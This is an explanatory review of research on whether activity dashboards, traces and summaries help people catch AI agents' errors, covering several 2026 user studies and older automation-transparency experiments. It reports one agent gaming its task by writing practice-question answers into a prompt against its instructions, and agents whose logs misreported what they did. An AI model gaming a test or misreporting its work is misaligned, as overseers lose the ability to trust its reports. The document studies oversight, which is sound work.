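# Activity dashboards and human oversight of AI agents: whether they help and what determines their use

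## What an activity dashboard shows and what oversight requires

An activity dashboard is a display that shows what one or more AI agents have done, are doing and are waiting for. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions, such as browsing websites, editing files or running code. Agents make mistakes, and because they often work while their users do something else, the mistakes can accumulate before anyone checks. The supervisor, meaning the person responsible for noticing and correcting an agent's mistakes, may be the agent's user, a developer or someone assigned by an employer. Software companies now offer dashboards to help supervisors keep track of agents. Only a few small, recent experiments bear directly on whether dashboards help supervisors catch errors.

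### One order, four displays

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, gave people an agent that operates a web browser. One task was to have it put a Hawaiian pizza from a particular restaurant into an online shopping cart. One participant added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The agent's log listed three items as added, and the participant read and believed this, but the cart in the browser held two.

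How easily a supervisor could notice the missing item depends on the display. The most detailed kind is the raw log, a machine-written list of the events in a run. GitLab's *Stream AI audit events to external destinations (Beta)* lists eleven event types for the agents on GitLab's platform, which software teams use to store and change code. They include the start and end of a session, the text sent to the language model and its reply, each use of a tool, the tool's response, and failures and retries. A similar log for the pizza order would have an entry for every click and every page. It might well contain evidence of the missing item, but hardly anyone who orders a pizza would read it.

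A trace records one agent's steps for a person to read. Participants in the pizza study used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research interface whose trace consists of the agent's plan, a line of text for each action and a summary for each group of actions. A live view of the browser appears beside the text, along with screenshots taken at regular intervals, and an icon next to each action opens the matching screenshot. Participants could therefore check the false statement in the text against the browser view and screenshots beside it.

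A summary is shorter still, with a few sentences on what the agent did and the result. The agent often writes it. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), a paper about agents' accounts of their own work, notes that many agent systems add a reflective summary at the end of a task or turn. A summary based on the mistaken log would presumably also report three items.

The last level is the dashboard tile, which holds a count or a status. For the pizza order, tiles would show one more session, some number of tool calls and the word "Completed". An activity dashboard in the strict sense is a display made of such tiles. It condenses the activity of one or more agents into an overview and usually lets the user open the underlying traces. SecureAuth, a vendor of access-control software, writes in its product documentation that "the dashboard is a summary, not the record."

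A program can run to its end and still do the wrong thing, and a "Completed" status records only that it ran to its end. In April 2026 Microsoft described one of its dashboard figures as the percentage of sessions that completed without errors, "meaning the agent finished the intended task". The pizza order with the missing item would count as a success on that figure, as long as nothing crashed.

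### Watching live, reviewing afterwards, auditing

A supervisor who watches an agent live can stop a harmful action before it takes effect, but has to keep watching for as long as the agent runs. Reviewing afterwards takes less attention and lets the supervisor compare the finished result with the trace, but it comes too late to stop an email the agent has already sent. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from Microsoft, where the authors also work. These developers rarely watched their agents live, and the form of oversight they discussed most was review of finished work. They also did a good deal before the agent started, such as restricting what it could access and drafting a plan with it, when a dashboard has no activity to show.

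Auditing is a different job. The auditor may never have given the agent a task, and wants to know which agents ran anywhere in the organisation last month, who started them, and whether they followed the rules.

GitLab's AI Governance Dashboard, still in beta in October 2026, is mainly for this third use. It covers GitLab's own agents as well as outside ones that run on developers' machines, such as Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. Three tiles at the top count the active agents, their sessions and their tool calls. Each tile covers either the last week or the last 30 days and includes a daily trend. For GitLab's own agents, a supervisor can open a session to see the developer's prompt, the tools the agent called, the model it used and the project it changed, then download an unalterable copy as evidence for an auditor.

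Users can't always get from a dashboard tile to the full trace, however. According to GitLab's *Audit AI events*, storage of session events is off by default, so an organisation has no stored record to open unless it switches storage on. Some automated workflows keep only metadata such as timing, model and tool names, without prompts or responses. A reviewer can tell from this metadata that an agent ran, but can learn little about whether it ran well. GitLab's setup for Cursor and Codex sends their sessions every 30 minutes, which is often enough for an audit but too slow for stopping an agent in the middle of a mistake. GitLab's *Sessions* describes a separate view where developers can follow their own agents and choose between all logs and a concise subset. GitLab deletes each session there 30 days after its last activity.

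Microsoft set May 1, 2026 for the general release of Agent 365, its system for managing agents across an organisation. Two Agent 365 displays present the same activity very differently. An Activity tab in Teams, the company's workplace chat program, is for watching or reviewing one session at a time. It shows the event that triggered the session, the agent's actions, an optional explanation of its reasoning, an AI-written summary and a status of Running, Completed or Failed. The agent's manager can see all its sessions, while other users can see at most their own. The other display is an overview for administrators. As of June 2026, it shows the number of agents in the organisation, the number of people using them, the total hours the agents worked, and cards for agents that have no owner, carry security risks or have had errors in their conversations.

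An administrator could learn a lot from that overview about who is responsible for what, but none of the cards measures whether the agents' work was right. An audit tool doesn't need to measure that, but without it, the fact that a company has an agent dashboard is very weak evidence that anyone there can spot a wrong answer.

### What human oversight is

In mid-2025, researchers from computer science, psychology, law and philosophy met for a week at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer-science seminars, to discuss what human oversight of AI should mean. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, reports that the seminar defined it as people monitoring AI-supported tasks and intervening in them, typically while the system is running, to mitigate risks sufficiently. Effective oversight depends on four conditions. The person needs a way of knowing what matters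 about the situation (epistemic access), causal power over what the system does, self-control, and fitting intentions, which roughly means wanting to do what the role requires.

A dashboard can provide some epistemic access and sometimes a stop button, but it cannot supply the intentions that oversight also requires. SecureAuth's dashboard lacks even a stop button, since the controls for revoking an agent's access or deleting the agent are on other pages.

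*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) develops the seminar's account into a framework in which oversight is deliberate. An organisation has to assign people to oversight and train them, because putting someone near a screen isn't enough. These overseers monitor the system, assess the risk, decide what to do, and then intervene or leave things alone. The effects feed into the next round of monitoring. Monitoring can fail in three ways. The display may lack the relevant cue, the overseer may not notice it, or the overseer may misread it. Intervention also requires, among other things, authority, skill, and an available action that addresses the problem.

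Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Experiments mostly count errors instead. This is easier and a reasonable substitute, but it gives a missing portion of fries the same weight as a deleted customer database.

### From display to correction

For the purpose of judging a display, the loop reduces to a chain of four steps. The supervisor looks at the display, detects the error, decides to act on it, and the action works. The probability that the supervisor corrects a given error is then

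P(corrected) = P(looks) × P(detects | looks) × P(acts | detects) × P(action works | acts)

where the vertical bar means "given that". Each factor is conditional on all the steps before it: the second, for instance, is the chance of detecting an error among the errors that the supervisor actually looked at, and the third applies only to errors already detected.

Every step can fail in practice. The developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study mostly did not look while the agent was running. The participant with the pizza order looked but did not notice the error. Another participant in that study, by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, noticed an error while an agent was collecting recipes for tuna appetisers but decided it was acceptable, which may have been sensible. One of the developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study had found that redirecting an agent mid-run does not get it back on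 track, so the only correction that worked was to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

An invented example shows how the steps combine. Suppose a supervisor looks at the relevant part of the display for 60% of errors, detects 40% of the errors looked at, acts on 70% of those detected, and succeeds in 90% of the attempts. Then

0.6 × 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.9 ≈ 0.15

and the supervisor corrects about 15% of errors. None of the four numbers is especially bad, and 85% of the errors survive.

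Now suppose that a better trace raises detection from 0.4 to 0.6. The result is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 23%. Keeping the original trace but getting the supervisor to look at 90% of errors instead of 60% gives the same result, 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.9, because both changes multiply one factor by 1.5. A perfect trace, with which a supervisor who looks never misses an error, would raise the figure only to 38%, because the supervisor would still not look at 40% of errors and some detected errors would still go uncorrected.

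This arithmetic assumes that the extra looks catch errors at the same rate as the old ones. If an employer orders people to open the dashboard more often, the new looks may be cursory. If they catch 10% of errors instead of 40%, average detection over all looks falls from 0.4 to 0.3, and the supervisor corrects about 17% of errors, barely more than at the start. This would look like a large success in a study that measured only how often people open a display. Giving each participant a trace and asking them to find the error would not solve the problem, because it doesn't test whether they would have opened the display in the first place.

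### What would count as better oversight

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of oversight that people tend to confuse. Perceived oversight is the supervisor's own assessment of how carefully and successfully they checked the agent's work. Behavioural oversight is what an observer can see them do, such as inspecting code, rereading the requirements, running extra tests or questioning the agent. Effective oversight is finding and correcting an error. One kind can occur without the others, as often happened in the paper's experiment with 36 users of a coding agent. The participant with the pizza order exercised behavioural oversight by reading the log, and may have felt the check was successful because they believed it, but the item was still missing.

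Measuring whether oversight is effective requires a known error. In an experiment, researchers can plant one, so they know if the supervisor missed it. An ordinary workplace has no list of the errors that everyone overlooked. Clicks, opened sessions and satisfaction ratings are easy to collect there, but they measure behaviour and perception, not whether supervisors catch errors.

Counting corrected errors is not enough to assess a supervisor, who can make two kinds of mistake. A supervisor can miss an error by accepting faulty work, which researchers call overreliance, or raise a false alarm by rejecting or interrupting correct work. False alarms matter because a supervisor who rejected everything would never miss an error but would make the agent pointless.

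Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a problem of signal detection, a branch of psychology that deals with exactly this pair of mistakes. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) sets out the basic distinction between sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from noise, and the threshold above which someone responds. Applied to oversight, sensitivity is how well the supervisor can tell faulty work from correct work, and the threshold is how suspicious the work must look before they object. The usual measure of sensitivity is

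d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where the hit rate is the share of faulty work that the supervisor flags, the false-alarm rate is the share of correct work that they flag, and z converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve. A d′ of zero means guessing.

Take another invented case, in which a supervisor judges 100 agent runs, 20 of them faulty, under three conditions.

| Condition | Faulty runs flagged (of 20) | Faulty runs missed | Correct runs flagged (of 80) | d′ |
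|---|---|---|---|---|
| No display | 10 | 10 | 13 | 1.0 |
| Display A | 14 | 6 | 25 | 1.0 |
| Display B | 14 | 6 | 13 | 1.5 |

Both displays cut the missed errors from ten to six. Display B makes the supervisor better at telling good runs from bad, while Display A only makes them more suspicious, and 25 of the 39 runs they flag with it have nothing wrong with them. Those false alarms could still be worthwhile if the agents are making payments and a second look takes a minute, but probably not if each flag halts an afternoon's work. A study that reported only the four additional errors caught could not distinguish the two displays.

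"This dashboard improves oversight" can therefore mean that, on the same tasks, supervisors with the dashboard correct a larger share of the actual errors than comparable supervisors without it, and that they don't achieve this merely by rejecting more correct work. An experiment could refute that claim.

An activity dashboard can save time, make people more comfortable with delegating, or let one person handle more agents, and an employer might reasonably pay for any of these. But these benefits do not imply better error correction. Participants using the interface that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not improve meaningfully. A supervisor who goes from four agents to eight and still corrects 15% of the errors doubles the work done but also lets through about twice as many mistakes.

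## Whether seeing an agent's steps helps people find its errors

The most direct evidence comes from three studies of Magentic-UI, the interface from the pizza order. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran each study with 12 participants. They first watched people use the existing interface, then compared three ways of summarising its trace, and finally tested a redesigned interface against the original. Eight people took part in both of the first two studies, so there were 28 participants in total, all employees of a large technology company with some experience of agents.

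Every participant could see a trace, so the results can suggest which displays work better, but they can't show whether people find more errors with a trace than without one.

### The aquarium tickets

In the observational study, each participant had the agent work on three tasks at once. Besides the pizza and the tuna appetisers, they asked it how much a family of two adults, a five-year-old and a two-year-old would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets, if the family went four times a year. The sum is simple:

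saving = 4 × (2a + b + c) − p

where a is the daily price for an adult, b and c are the daily prices for the two children, and p is the total price of the passes. Finding the right prices is harder. The aquarium charged different amounts on different days, and a buyer had to tick a box to claim residency in Washington State. Any mistake in a daily price also counts four times. If the agent puts the five-year-old's ticket $5 too low, the saving comes out $20 too low, and an answer that is off by $20 looks no stranger than the right one.

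Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common error was guessing. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Half of the participants in those attempts noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. Three people noticed that prices depended on the day, and they wanted to handle this differently, using the average, the maximum or only the weekend prices. Only two noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington. Magentic-UI had prompted one of them, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment. The researchers counted default assumptions like this one as correct unless the participant had specified otherwise, so a stricter count could only have added wrong answers.

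Ten out of twelve is how often the person and the agent together failed, not how often people overlooked an error. The three people who noticed that the price was a guess still failed to find the right number.

Many participants concentrated on the final answer, and several opened the trace only if something in the answer looked unlikely. This saves time but is likely to miss a wrong amount of money that looks plausible. One participant noticed that the agent was not on the aquarium's official website but decided, "I'm just gonna trust it." Others complained that the plans, text and screenshots were repetitive, and that it was hard to resume following them after doing something else.

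### Flowchart, citations or requirements

Because participants found the trace too long, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three summaries of it. The Flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes in order. The Citation design briefly described the answer and how the agent had reached it, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. The Specification design started from the task rather than the agent's steps, with a checklist of requirements for a correct answer, such as searching only for Friday trains when the user wants to travel on a Friday, and a list of assumptions the agent had made. The full trace stayed available next to each summary.

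Participants imagined coming back to a finished task and judged whether the agent's answer was correct. Each design came with two wrong answers and one correct one.

| Design | Wrong answers identified | Correct answers accepted | Average time on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 427 seconds |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 294 seconds |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 542 seconds |

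The gap between the best and worst designs is only six judgements. A bigger problem is that each design was tested on different tasks. One wrong answer under Flowchart was a link to the wrong set of dog genome files, which few people could recognise as wrong on sight. One under Specification was a list of five gyms near a museum in West Virginia, three of which didn't belong on it. The gyms may have been easier to check, and the data can't rule this out.

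Participants could also answer that they had too little information to decide. During the study the researchers realised that this was a reasonable response to some tasks, and before the analysis they decided where to count it as correct. They counted it as correct for both wrong answers under the Citation design but for only one of the two under each of the other designs, which may make Citation look better than it was.

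People also took longer with Specification, and they went back to the original trace eight times, compared with four times with Flowchart and twice with Citation. Some of Specification's apparent advantage may therefore come from the extra checking it prompted. That would still be useful if people checked as much outside the study, but someone who has delegated a task to save time is unlikely to spend nine minutes reviewing the result.

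On average, participants liked Specification best and the full Magentic-UI trace least. But when the researchers asked eight of them which display would best support checking, the full trace ranked first. Participants seem to have known that the detail was valuable but not wanted to read it.

### Faster and more confident, but hardly more accurate

The third study was a controlled experiment. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, four with a reconstruction of the original interface and four with a redesigned one. Half the answers in each set were wrong. The researchers balanced the tasks and their order across the two interfaces, which removed the main weakness of the earlier comparison.

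The redesign kept the full trace and added a list of requirements and assumptions, each linked to the text or screenshot behind it. A requirement had a green check mark if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, and a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Participants had about five minutes per answer, but the limit was not enforced.

Participants judged 73% of the answers correctly with the original interface (35 of 48) and 77% with the redesign (37 of 48). The average times the paper gives for each kind of judgement are consistent with only one breakdown of these totals. Participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, but wrongly rejected two correct answers with the original and none with the redesign. The redesign therefore did not help them catch more errors overall. Fewer false alarms would be useful, but a difference of two judgements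 is weak evidence.

The redesign may have helped participants catch errors sooner. When they correctly identified a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds on average with the redesign and 271 seconds with the original. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report such differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. For the time saving, g is −0.65, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.54 to 0.12, so the data are also compatible with no saving. For accuracy, g is 0.18, with an interval from −0.52 to 0.94. That interval includes both a large improvement and a moderate decline, so the result does not show that the redesign has no effect on accuracy.

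The results for confidence are more worrying. Participants rated their confidence from 1 to 7, where 3 means "somewhat confident", 4 "moderately confident" and 5 "quite confident".

| Judgement | Confidence, original interface | Confidence, redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Rejected a wrong answer | 3.54 | 4.23 |

Confidence in wrongly accepted answers rose from 3.6 to 4.8. This is the largest effect in the experiment (g = 0.85), but its interval runs from 0.01 to 1.88 and each interface had only 11 such judgements.

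The first two rows show how the rise could make errors harder to find. With the original interface, people felt much less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a correct one, so their doubt was a useful sign that an answer needed rechecking. With the redesign, that difference disappeared. A supervisor who has time to recheck only a few answers will naturally choose the ones they feel least sure about, which with the redesign would have been no better than picking at random among the accepted answers.

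Participants could use the web, and many simply redid the task themselves. Someone who looks up the museum's ticket prices doesn't depend much on either interface, which may have narrowed the difference between the two accuracy figures. Several participants said they would not do this in everyday life, at least for low-stakes tasks. The experiment also covered only the review of finished work.

The researchers also wrote the annotations by hand. In a real product, another AI model would presumably have to produce the requirements, assumptions and highlights, and it would make mistakes of its own.

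### Why wrong answers get through

The most obvious reason people miss errors in an agent's steps is the length of the record. Hutter and Pradel (2026), in *AgentStepper*, cite averages from 23,000 to 1.2 million tokens per run, depending on the software agent. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. The guessed aquarium price would be one line in such a record, with nothing to set it apart. Attention can also fade during a task. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* describes a study of four software engineers who became less attentive as they worked and overlooked details of what their assistant had produced.

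Shortening the record creates a different problem. If a summary of the aquarium run read "Looked up ticket prices and calculated the cost of four visits", it would be defensible, but readers couldn't see the guess.

A summary mostly shows the agent's plan, and agents often have good plans. When participants in the comparison of the three designs accepted a wrong answer, they most often explained that the process looked reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". But a sensible plan is only evidence that the agent set out to do the right thing. Looking up the prices, adding them and subtracting the cost of the passes is a sensible plan, but it gives the wrong answer if one of the prices is a guess. This would explain why Flowchart did worst, since it shows the order of the steps well and their execution poorly, but the unbalanced tasks would explain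 it equally well.

The mere presence of evidence also reassured people. Some participants accepted a wrong answer because there was a screenshot for every criterion they could think of, and when a claim had several screenshots, some did not look at every one. In the controlled experiment, participants often checked the parts where a check gives a clear result, such as the arithmetic or whether the text matched the picture. This gave them some reason to feel careful, but they missed an error somewhere else.

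The green check marks probably added to the false confidence. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect this too, though they did not test the marks separately. The researchers set the marks according to the agent's own account, so a requirement got a green mark even if the agent had wrongly recorded meeting it. This is realistic, because a display that draws only on the trace has no other source. But a check mark normally means that somebody has checked, so it made the agent's claim more convincing, and readers could easily count the mark as separate evidence when it only repeated the claim. One participant complained that the system seemed "100% confident" whenever a mark appeared.

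People can also miss what an agent does when they watch it live. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of agents on websites with manipulative designs, eight participants described switching back and forth between the agent's written plan and its live actions. They often missed actions because the screen changed too quickly.

### What a list of actions leaves out

Two of the four wrong answers in the controlled experiment were omissions. The agent reported that no film with Isabelle Adjani met a set of criteria, although *Nosferatu the Vampyre* did, and it named one member of Apple's board when three fitted the question. A trace of such a run can accurately list every page the agent opened and still not include the missing film, because the agent never found it. Similarly, in the tuna task the agent usually failed to scroll down to the appetiser section, and a log of its actions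 has no entry for a step it didn't take.

A reader who follows the trace step by step tends to see what the agent saw. One participant in the comparison study objected to citations for this reason: "We can only validate by the path they go through."

Requirements can help because they come from the task. Someone can write them down before the agent starts, so they don't depend on what the agent does. If one requirement is "price for a five-year-old found on the aquarium's website" and the agent only estimated the price, the checklist will show that the requirement wasn't met, as long as whoever fills it in is honest.

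Showing the agent's assumptions also helps because users can recognise a false statement about themselves without searching a long record for a mistake. In two tasks involving the same family, the agent made opposite assumptions about residency, apparently because the pages were laid out differently. It consistently assumed that the family lived in Washington when using the Seattle Children's Museum page, which lists all prices together, but not when using the aquarium page, where residents have to tick a box. The aquarium record contained no action that revealed the assumption, since the agent merely left the box alone. A line such as "Assumes you do not live in Washington" lets users spot the error quickly, because they know where they live.

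It also matters whether the display separates information the agent could not find from information that counts against an answer. "No gyms available" could mean that the agent checked every gym in the area and ruled them all out, or that it could not find their opening hours. One participant ranked Specification first because it showed what the agent could not find, while the other two designs conveyed confidence "when there really wasn't any".

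This is a good argument, but the only experimental support for it is the unbalanced comparison and what participants said they liked. The redesigned interface showed requirements, assumptions and a separate mark for unknown information, yet people using it still missed 11 of 24 wrong answers. Two participants worried that a very short list of assumptions meant that some were missing, and others found the amount of material overwhelming. The assumptions may have helped while the green check marks did equal harm. Testing the assumptions and the missing information without any check marks would be a simple way to find out.

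### Looking something up and noticing a mistake

Other trace displays have produced better results, but in studies with easier tasks. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) presents a dashboard that draws each agent as a worker at a desk in a pixel-art office. The dashboard can show several agents, but participants in the user study read one run at a time. Eight participants answered 14 or 15 questions about one run in AgentGUI and as many about another run in the Hermes Dashboard, the standard viewer for the same agent. The questions included how long the agent spent on a step, which files it produced and what went wrong in a command.

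With AgentGUI, the participants took 90 seconds per question and answered 93% correctly, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with the older viewer. Part of the difference in accuracy comes from one score of 50% with the older viewer. Without that score, the older viewer's average would be about 84%.

The time saving looks fairly solid for such a small sample. Zhao and colleagues measured each participant's time difference between the two viewers, then calculated how often the average difference would be at least as large if the sign of each difference were random. Eight people give 2⁸ = 256 combinations of signs, and 6 were at least as extreme as the real result, so p = 0.023. For questions about time spent, p was 0.008, or 2 in 256. This is the lowest value possible with eight people, and it occurs only if all eight were faster with the same viewer.

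So AgentGUI probably makes a run easier to read. But the participants knew what they were looking for, and the quiz gave them guidance on where to find it. A supervisor normally has neither kind of help. In one run, an agent that was supposed to improve a prompt for answering medical questions committed a serious violation by writing the answers to the practice questions into the prompt, against its instructions. The prompt scored 100% on the practice questions and 42% on the real test. This run would have been a good test of whether people notice a violation without being asked, but the study did not measure that.

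Hutter and Pradel report the strongest results, for AgentStepper, a debugger for software agents that lets a developer pause a run, step through it and edit what the agent sends to its tools. In a study with 12 participants, 60% of attempts to find a bug in an agent's program succeeded with AgentStepper, compared with 17% of attempts by people who read the raw log in a tool of their choice. Scores on a question about what the agent had done barely differed, at 67% with AgentStepper and 64% with the raw log.

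The debugging result shows that a display can make a large difference to people who are already looking for a fault. The participants' task was to debug, so they had good reason to suspect a problem, and they could experiment with the run as well as read about it. The raw log is also a weaker baseline than the Magentic-UI trace. The result is still useful for developers who repair agents, but it may not apply to a user who receives a tidy answer and has no particular reason to doubt it.

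*Graphectory Viewer* (2026) describes another assigned search, in which five participants looked for runs with given features, such as a command that the agent repeated at least 20 times. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) presents VibeTrace, which draws a coding agent's run as a branching diagram and marks errors in red. In one example case, a user saw three red marks, worked out that the agent lacked permission to save its files, and knew how to fix the problem. The paper's example cases show that the diagram can help users find errors, but the paper doesn't measure how often it does. The errors in that case had also produced error messages. A defect that produces no error message, like those in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, would not get a red mark on that basis.

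### Older experiments with drones and control rooms

Human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, has a longer record of experiments on what its researchers call agent transparency. Much of this work follows the situation-awareness-based agent transparency model, which Chen and colleagues published in 2014. Situation awareness means knowing what is going on, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The model therefore has three levels of information: the agent's goals and intentions, its reasoning, and the outcomes it expects. A typical experiment compares a display of only the first level with a display of all three.

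van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments, eight of which used this model. They call the effect of transparency on situation awareness and performance promising, with no added mental workload, in cases where people respond to an agent's proposals or supervise it and step in when necessary. They did not extend this conclusion to the six experiments in which people only monitored. Most of the experiments had students or other laypeople as participants, and sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176.

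A later experiment, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), shows how the favourable results come about. In it, 131 undergraduates each completed 200 short missions, choosing the better of two uncrewed vehicles each time. A program called the Recommender proposed one and was right 75% of the time. With high transparency, participants also saw bar graphs of how the program had scored each vehicle, with a symbol for every environmental factor, such as rain, that it had taken into account. If the program had not accounted for rain, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not on the graph.

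These conditions were close to ideal for catching an error. Participants chose between two options using explicit rules, saw all the evidence on one screen, and learned after every mission whether they had been right. The graphs also showed what the program had actually calculated, whereas the pizza log listed an item that was never in the cart.

Even so, greater transparency did not make the students better at rejecting wrong advice. They accepted correct advice more often, decided faster and found the work easier. Their d′, which measures how well they told good advice from bad overall, went up, but they also became more inclined to agree. In supervision terms, they raised fewer false alarms but missed about the same share of errors. Judgements in the controlled Magentic-UI experiment show the same pattern.

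Accepting more correct advice can improve overall accuracy a good deal, even if people catch no more errors. The advice is right in 75 out of 100 missions, so if people accept 8% more of the correct advice, they make six more correct decisions. This helps an officer who has to choose vehicles quickly. A supervisor whose job is to find the 25 errors saves time but doesn't find more of them.

Some earlier experiments discussed in the 2024 paper had even less favourable results. Bhaskara and colleagues found in 2021 that more transparency made people worse at rejecting wrong advice. Gegoff and colleagues found in 2023 that it helped people reject wrong advice when they had learned beforehand that the program was unreliable, but not when they believed it was reliable. Like the debugging result, this suggests that people benefit more from a detailed display when they expect to find errors. *The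 Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023) reports that people with a more transparent display checked the automation less and were no more accurate. The paper presents the reduced checking as a benefit, which is fair as far as time is concerned.

Researchers have tried to help people use the information better. In the 2024 experiment, about half of the students were told whether the program was "highly" (90%) or "somewhat" (60%) confident. They agreed with it more in the first case and less in the second, but overall accuracy did not change. Showing a percentage next to each green check mark might well have the same result. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, participants whose trust was poorly calibrated received a message to take their time and check the display carefully, but their accuracy did not improve. *The benefits of automation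 transparency* (2025) reports that transparency improved accuracy only for people with better control of their attention.

*Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) also reports that extra information on a display improved performance only when a recommendation came with it. This counts against activity dashboards in particular, since a tile showing a count or a status doesn't recommend anything. Rajabiyazdi combined ten experiments in a meta-analysis and could not conclude that automation transparency improves task performance on average.

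The closest thing to an activity dashboard in this literature comes from a nuclear control room. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe three experiments that Skraaning and Jamieson ran with licensed operators. In the first two, the displays gave extra information about individual components of the plant, much of it right beside those components. Operators responded faster to disturbances and noticed more deviations from normal operation.

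In the third experiment, an automated agent carried out the cold start-up of a whole plant. Some operators had separate displays showing the agent's current step, its past activities and any alerts, while the others had to work out what was happening from the plant's own readings. The displays brought no clear benefit, and the operators who had them detected fewer deviations and verified less of the system's information. A likely explanation is that they watched the agent instead of the plant, much as the participant with the pizza read the log instead of looking in the cart.

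## How the task decides which errors get noticed

The same person using the same display may notice one error at once and miss another completely. A lot depends on whether there is a test of the result that doesn't rely on the agent's own account, and whether the error makes that test fail. Software is convenient for studying this because developers routinely run automatic tests on new code.

### Silent and visible defects

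In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, 36 participants each completed six short Python tasks, three in each of two rounds. A coding agent wrote the first version of the code for each task. In every round, its code was correct for one task, had a silent defect in another and had a visible defect in the third. A silent defect produces no warning and passes the available checks. The visible defects were crude, such as a function that returned nothing, and they made the checks fail with a comment that explained the problem.

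Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, reopen the list of requirements and question the agent. The code had to pass the checks before they could hand in their work. The researchers had told them that the checks covered only basic functionality and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement.

Participants found and fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round (27.8%). After seeing the results for their first three solutions, they fixed 18 of 35 in the second round (51.4%). Visible defects gave them little trouble, partly because nobody could submit code that failed the checks. A visible defect stopped participants whether or not they were paying attention. This is good evidence for checks that block faulty work, but weaker evidence about what people notice on a screen.

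How much should a pass reassure a supervisor? Suppose a share p of the agent's work is faulty and the check catches a share c of the faulty work. Among the work that passes, the share that is still faulty is

P(faulty | pass) = p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)]

In the experiment, two of every three first versions were faulty and the checks caught half of those, so p = 2/3 and c = 1/2. The formula gives 1/2, so a first version that passed was as likely to be wrong as right. If an agent got only 10% of its work wrong and the check again caught half the faults, a pass would lower the risk from 10% to about 5%. That is useful, but supervisors rarely know c, and a tile that reads "Passed" doesn't show it.

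Participants treated a pass as much stronger evidence than it was. Dissanayake and colleagues had confidence ratings for 43 attempts in which a silent defect survived, and in 34 of them (79%) the participant gave a 4 or 5 out of 5. In the second round, average confidence was 4.22 for solved defects and 3.94 for unsolved ones, a difference too small to help anyone choose which work to recheck. Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, at 4.14 for solved defects and 3.49 for unsolved ones. But these ratings were mostly useful for comparing one person's tasks, because people who generally rated themselves as thorough did not check more than others.

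The averages also hide very large differences between tasks.

| Task | Silent defect | Solved | Mean confidence (1–5) | Mean time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | Ignored refunds instead of subtracting them | 9 of 12 (75%) | 4.50 | 6.1 |
| Tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 (50%) | 3.83 | 10.1 |
| Waitlist | Kept a member's first-listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 (45%) | 4.27 | 6.4 |
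| Equipment | Kept a machine's first-listed status, not the latest | 4 of 12 (33%) | 4.00 | 7.9 |
| Attendance | Dropped people from their second class | 3 of 12 (25%) | 4.08 | 7.3 |
| Conflicts | Merged back-to-back classes into one | 1 of 12 (8%) | 4.08 | 8.7 |

The researchers had seen nothing in the pilot sessions to suggest this spread. One plausible explanation is that everyone knows a refund should reduce a bill, so a total that ignores it looks wrong, while a room booked from 9 to 11 looks normal unless the reader remembers that it should be two separate classes. With about 12 people per task, the exact percentages are uncertain, and a different set of six defects could easily have produced a different average.

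Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent-defect tasks they solved and 5.8 minutes on those they didn't. But the time on solved tasks includes fixing the defect as well as finding it, and participants spent longer on Conflicts than on Billing, with far worse results. The difference therefore doesn't show that five more minutes of looking would have solved the rest.

Participants also spent more time without typing in tasks they solved (62%) than in tasks they didn't (43%), presumably because they were reading or thinking. A manager who judged supervisors by their keystrokes would therefore rank the better ones lower. The researchers recorded eye movements and heart measurements with smart glasses and a watch, but neither reliably predicted who would find a defect.

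Skill in Python did matter. Participants who called themselves beginners solved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the 17% and 57% represent about 2 of 12 defects and 8 of 14. Skill correlated moderately with success (ρ = 0.34, p = 0.041), but experience with AI agents showed no association with it. Delegating to agents every day doesn't seem to teach people to check the agents' work. The beginners were not correspondingly less confident, which is awkward for employers who hope that an agent will let less skilled staff do skilled work.

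### Checks that could not find the error

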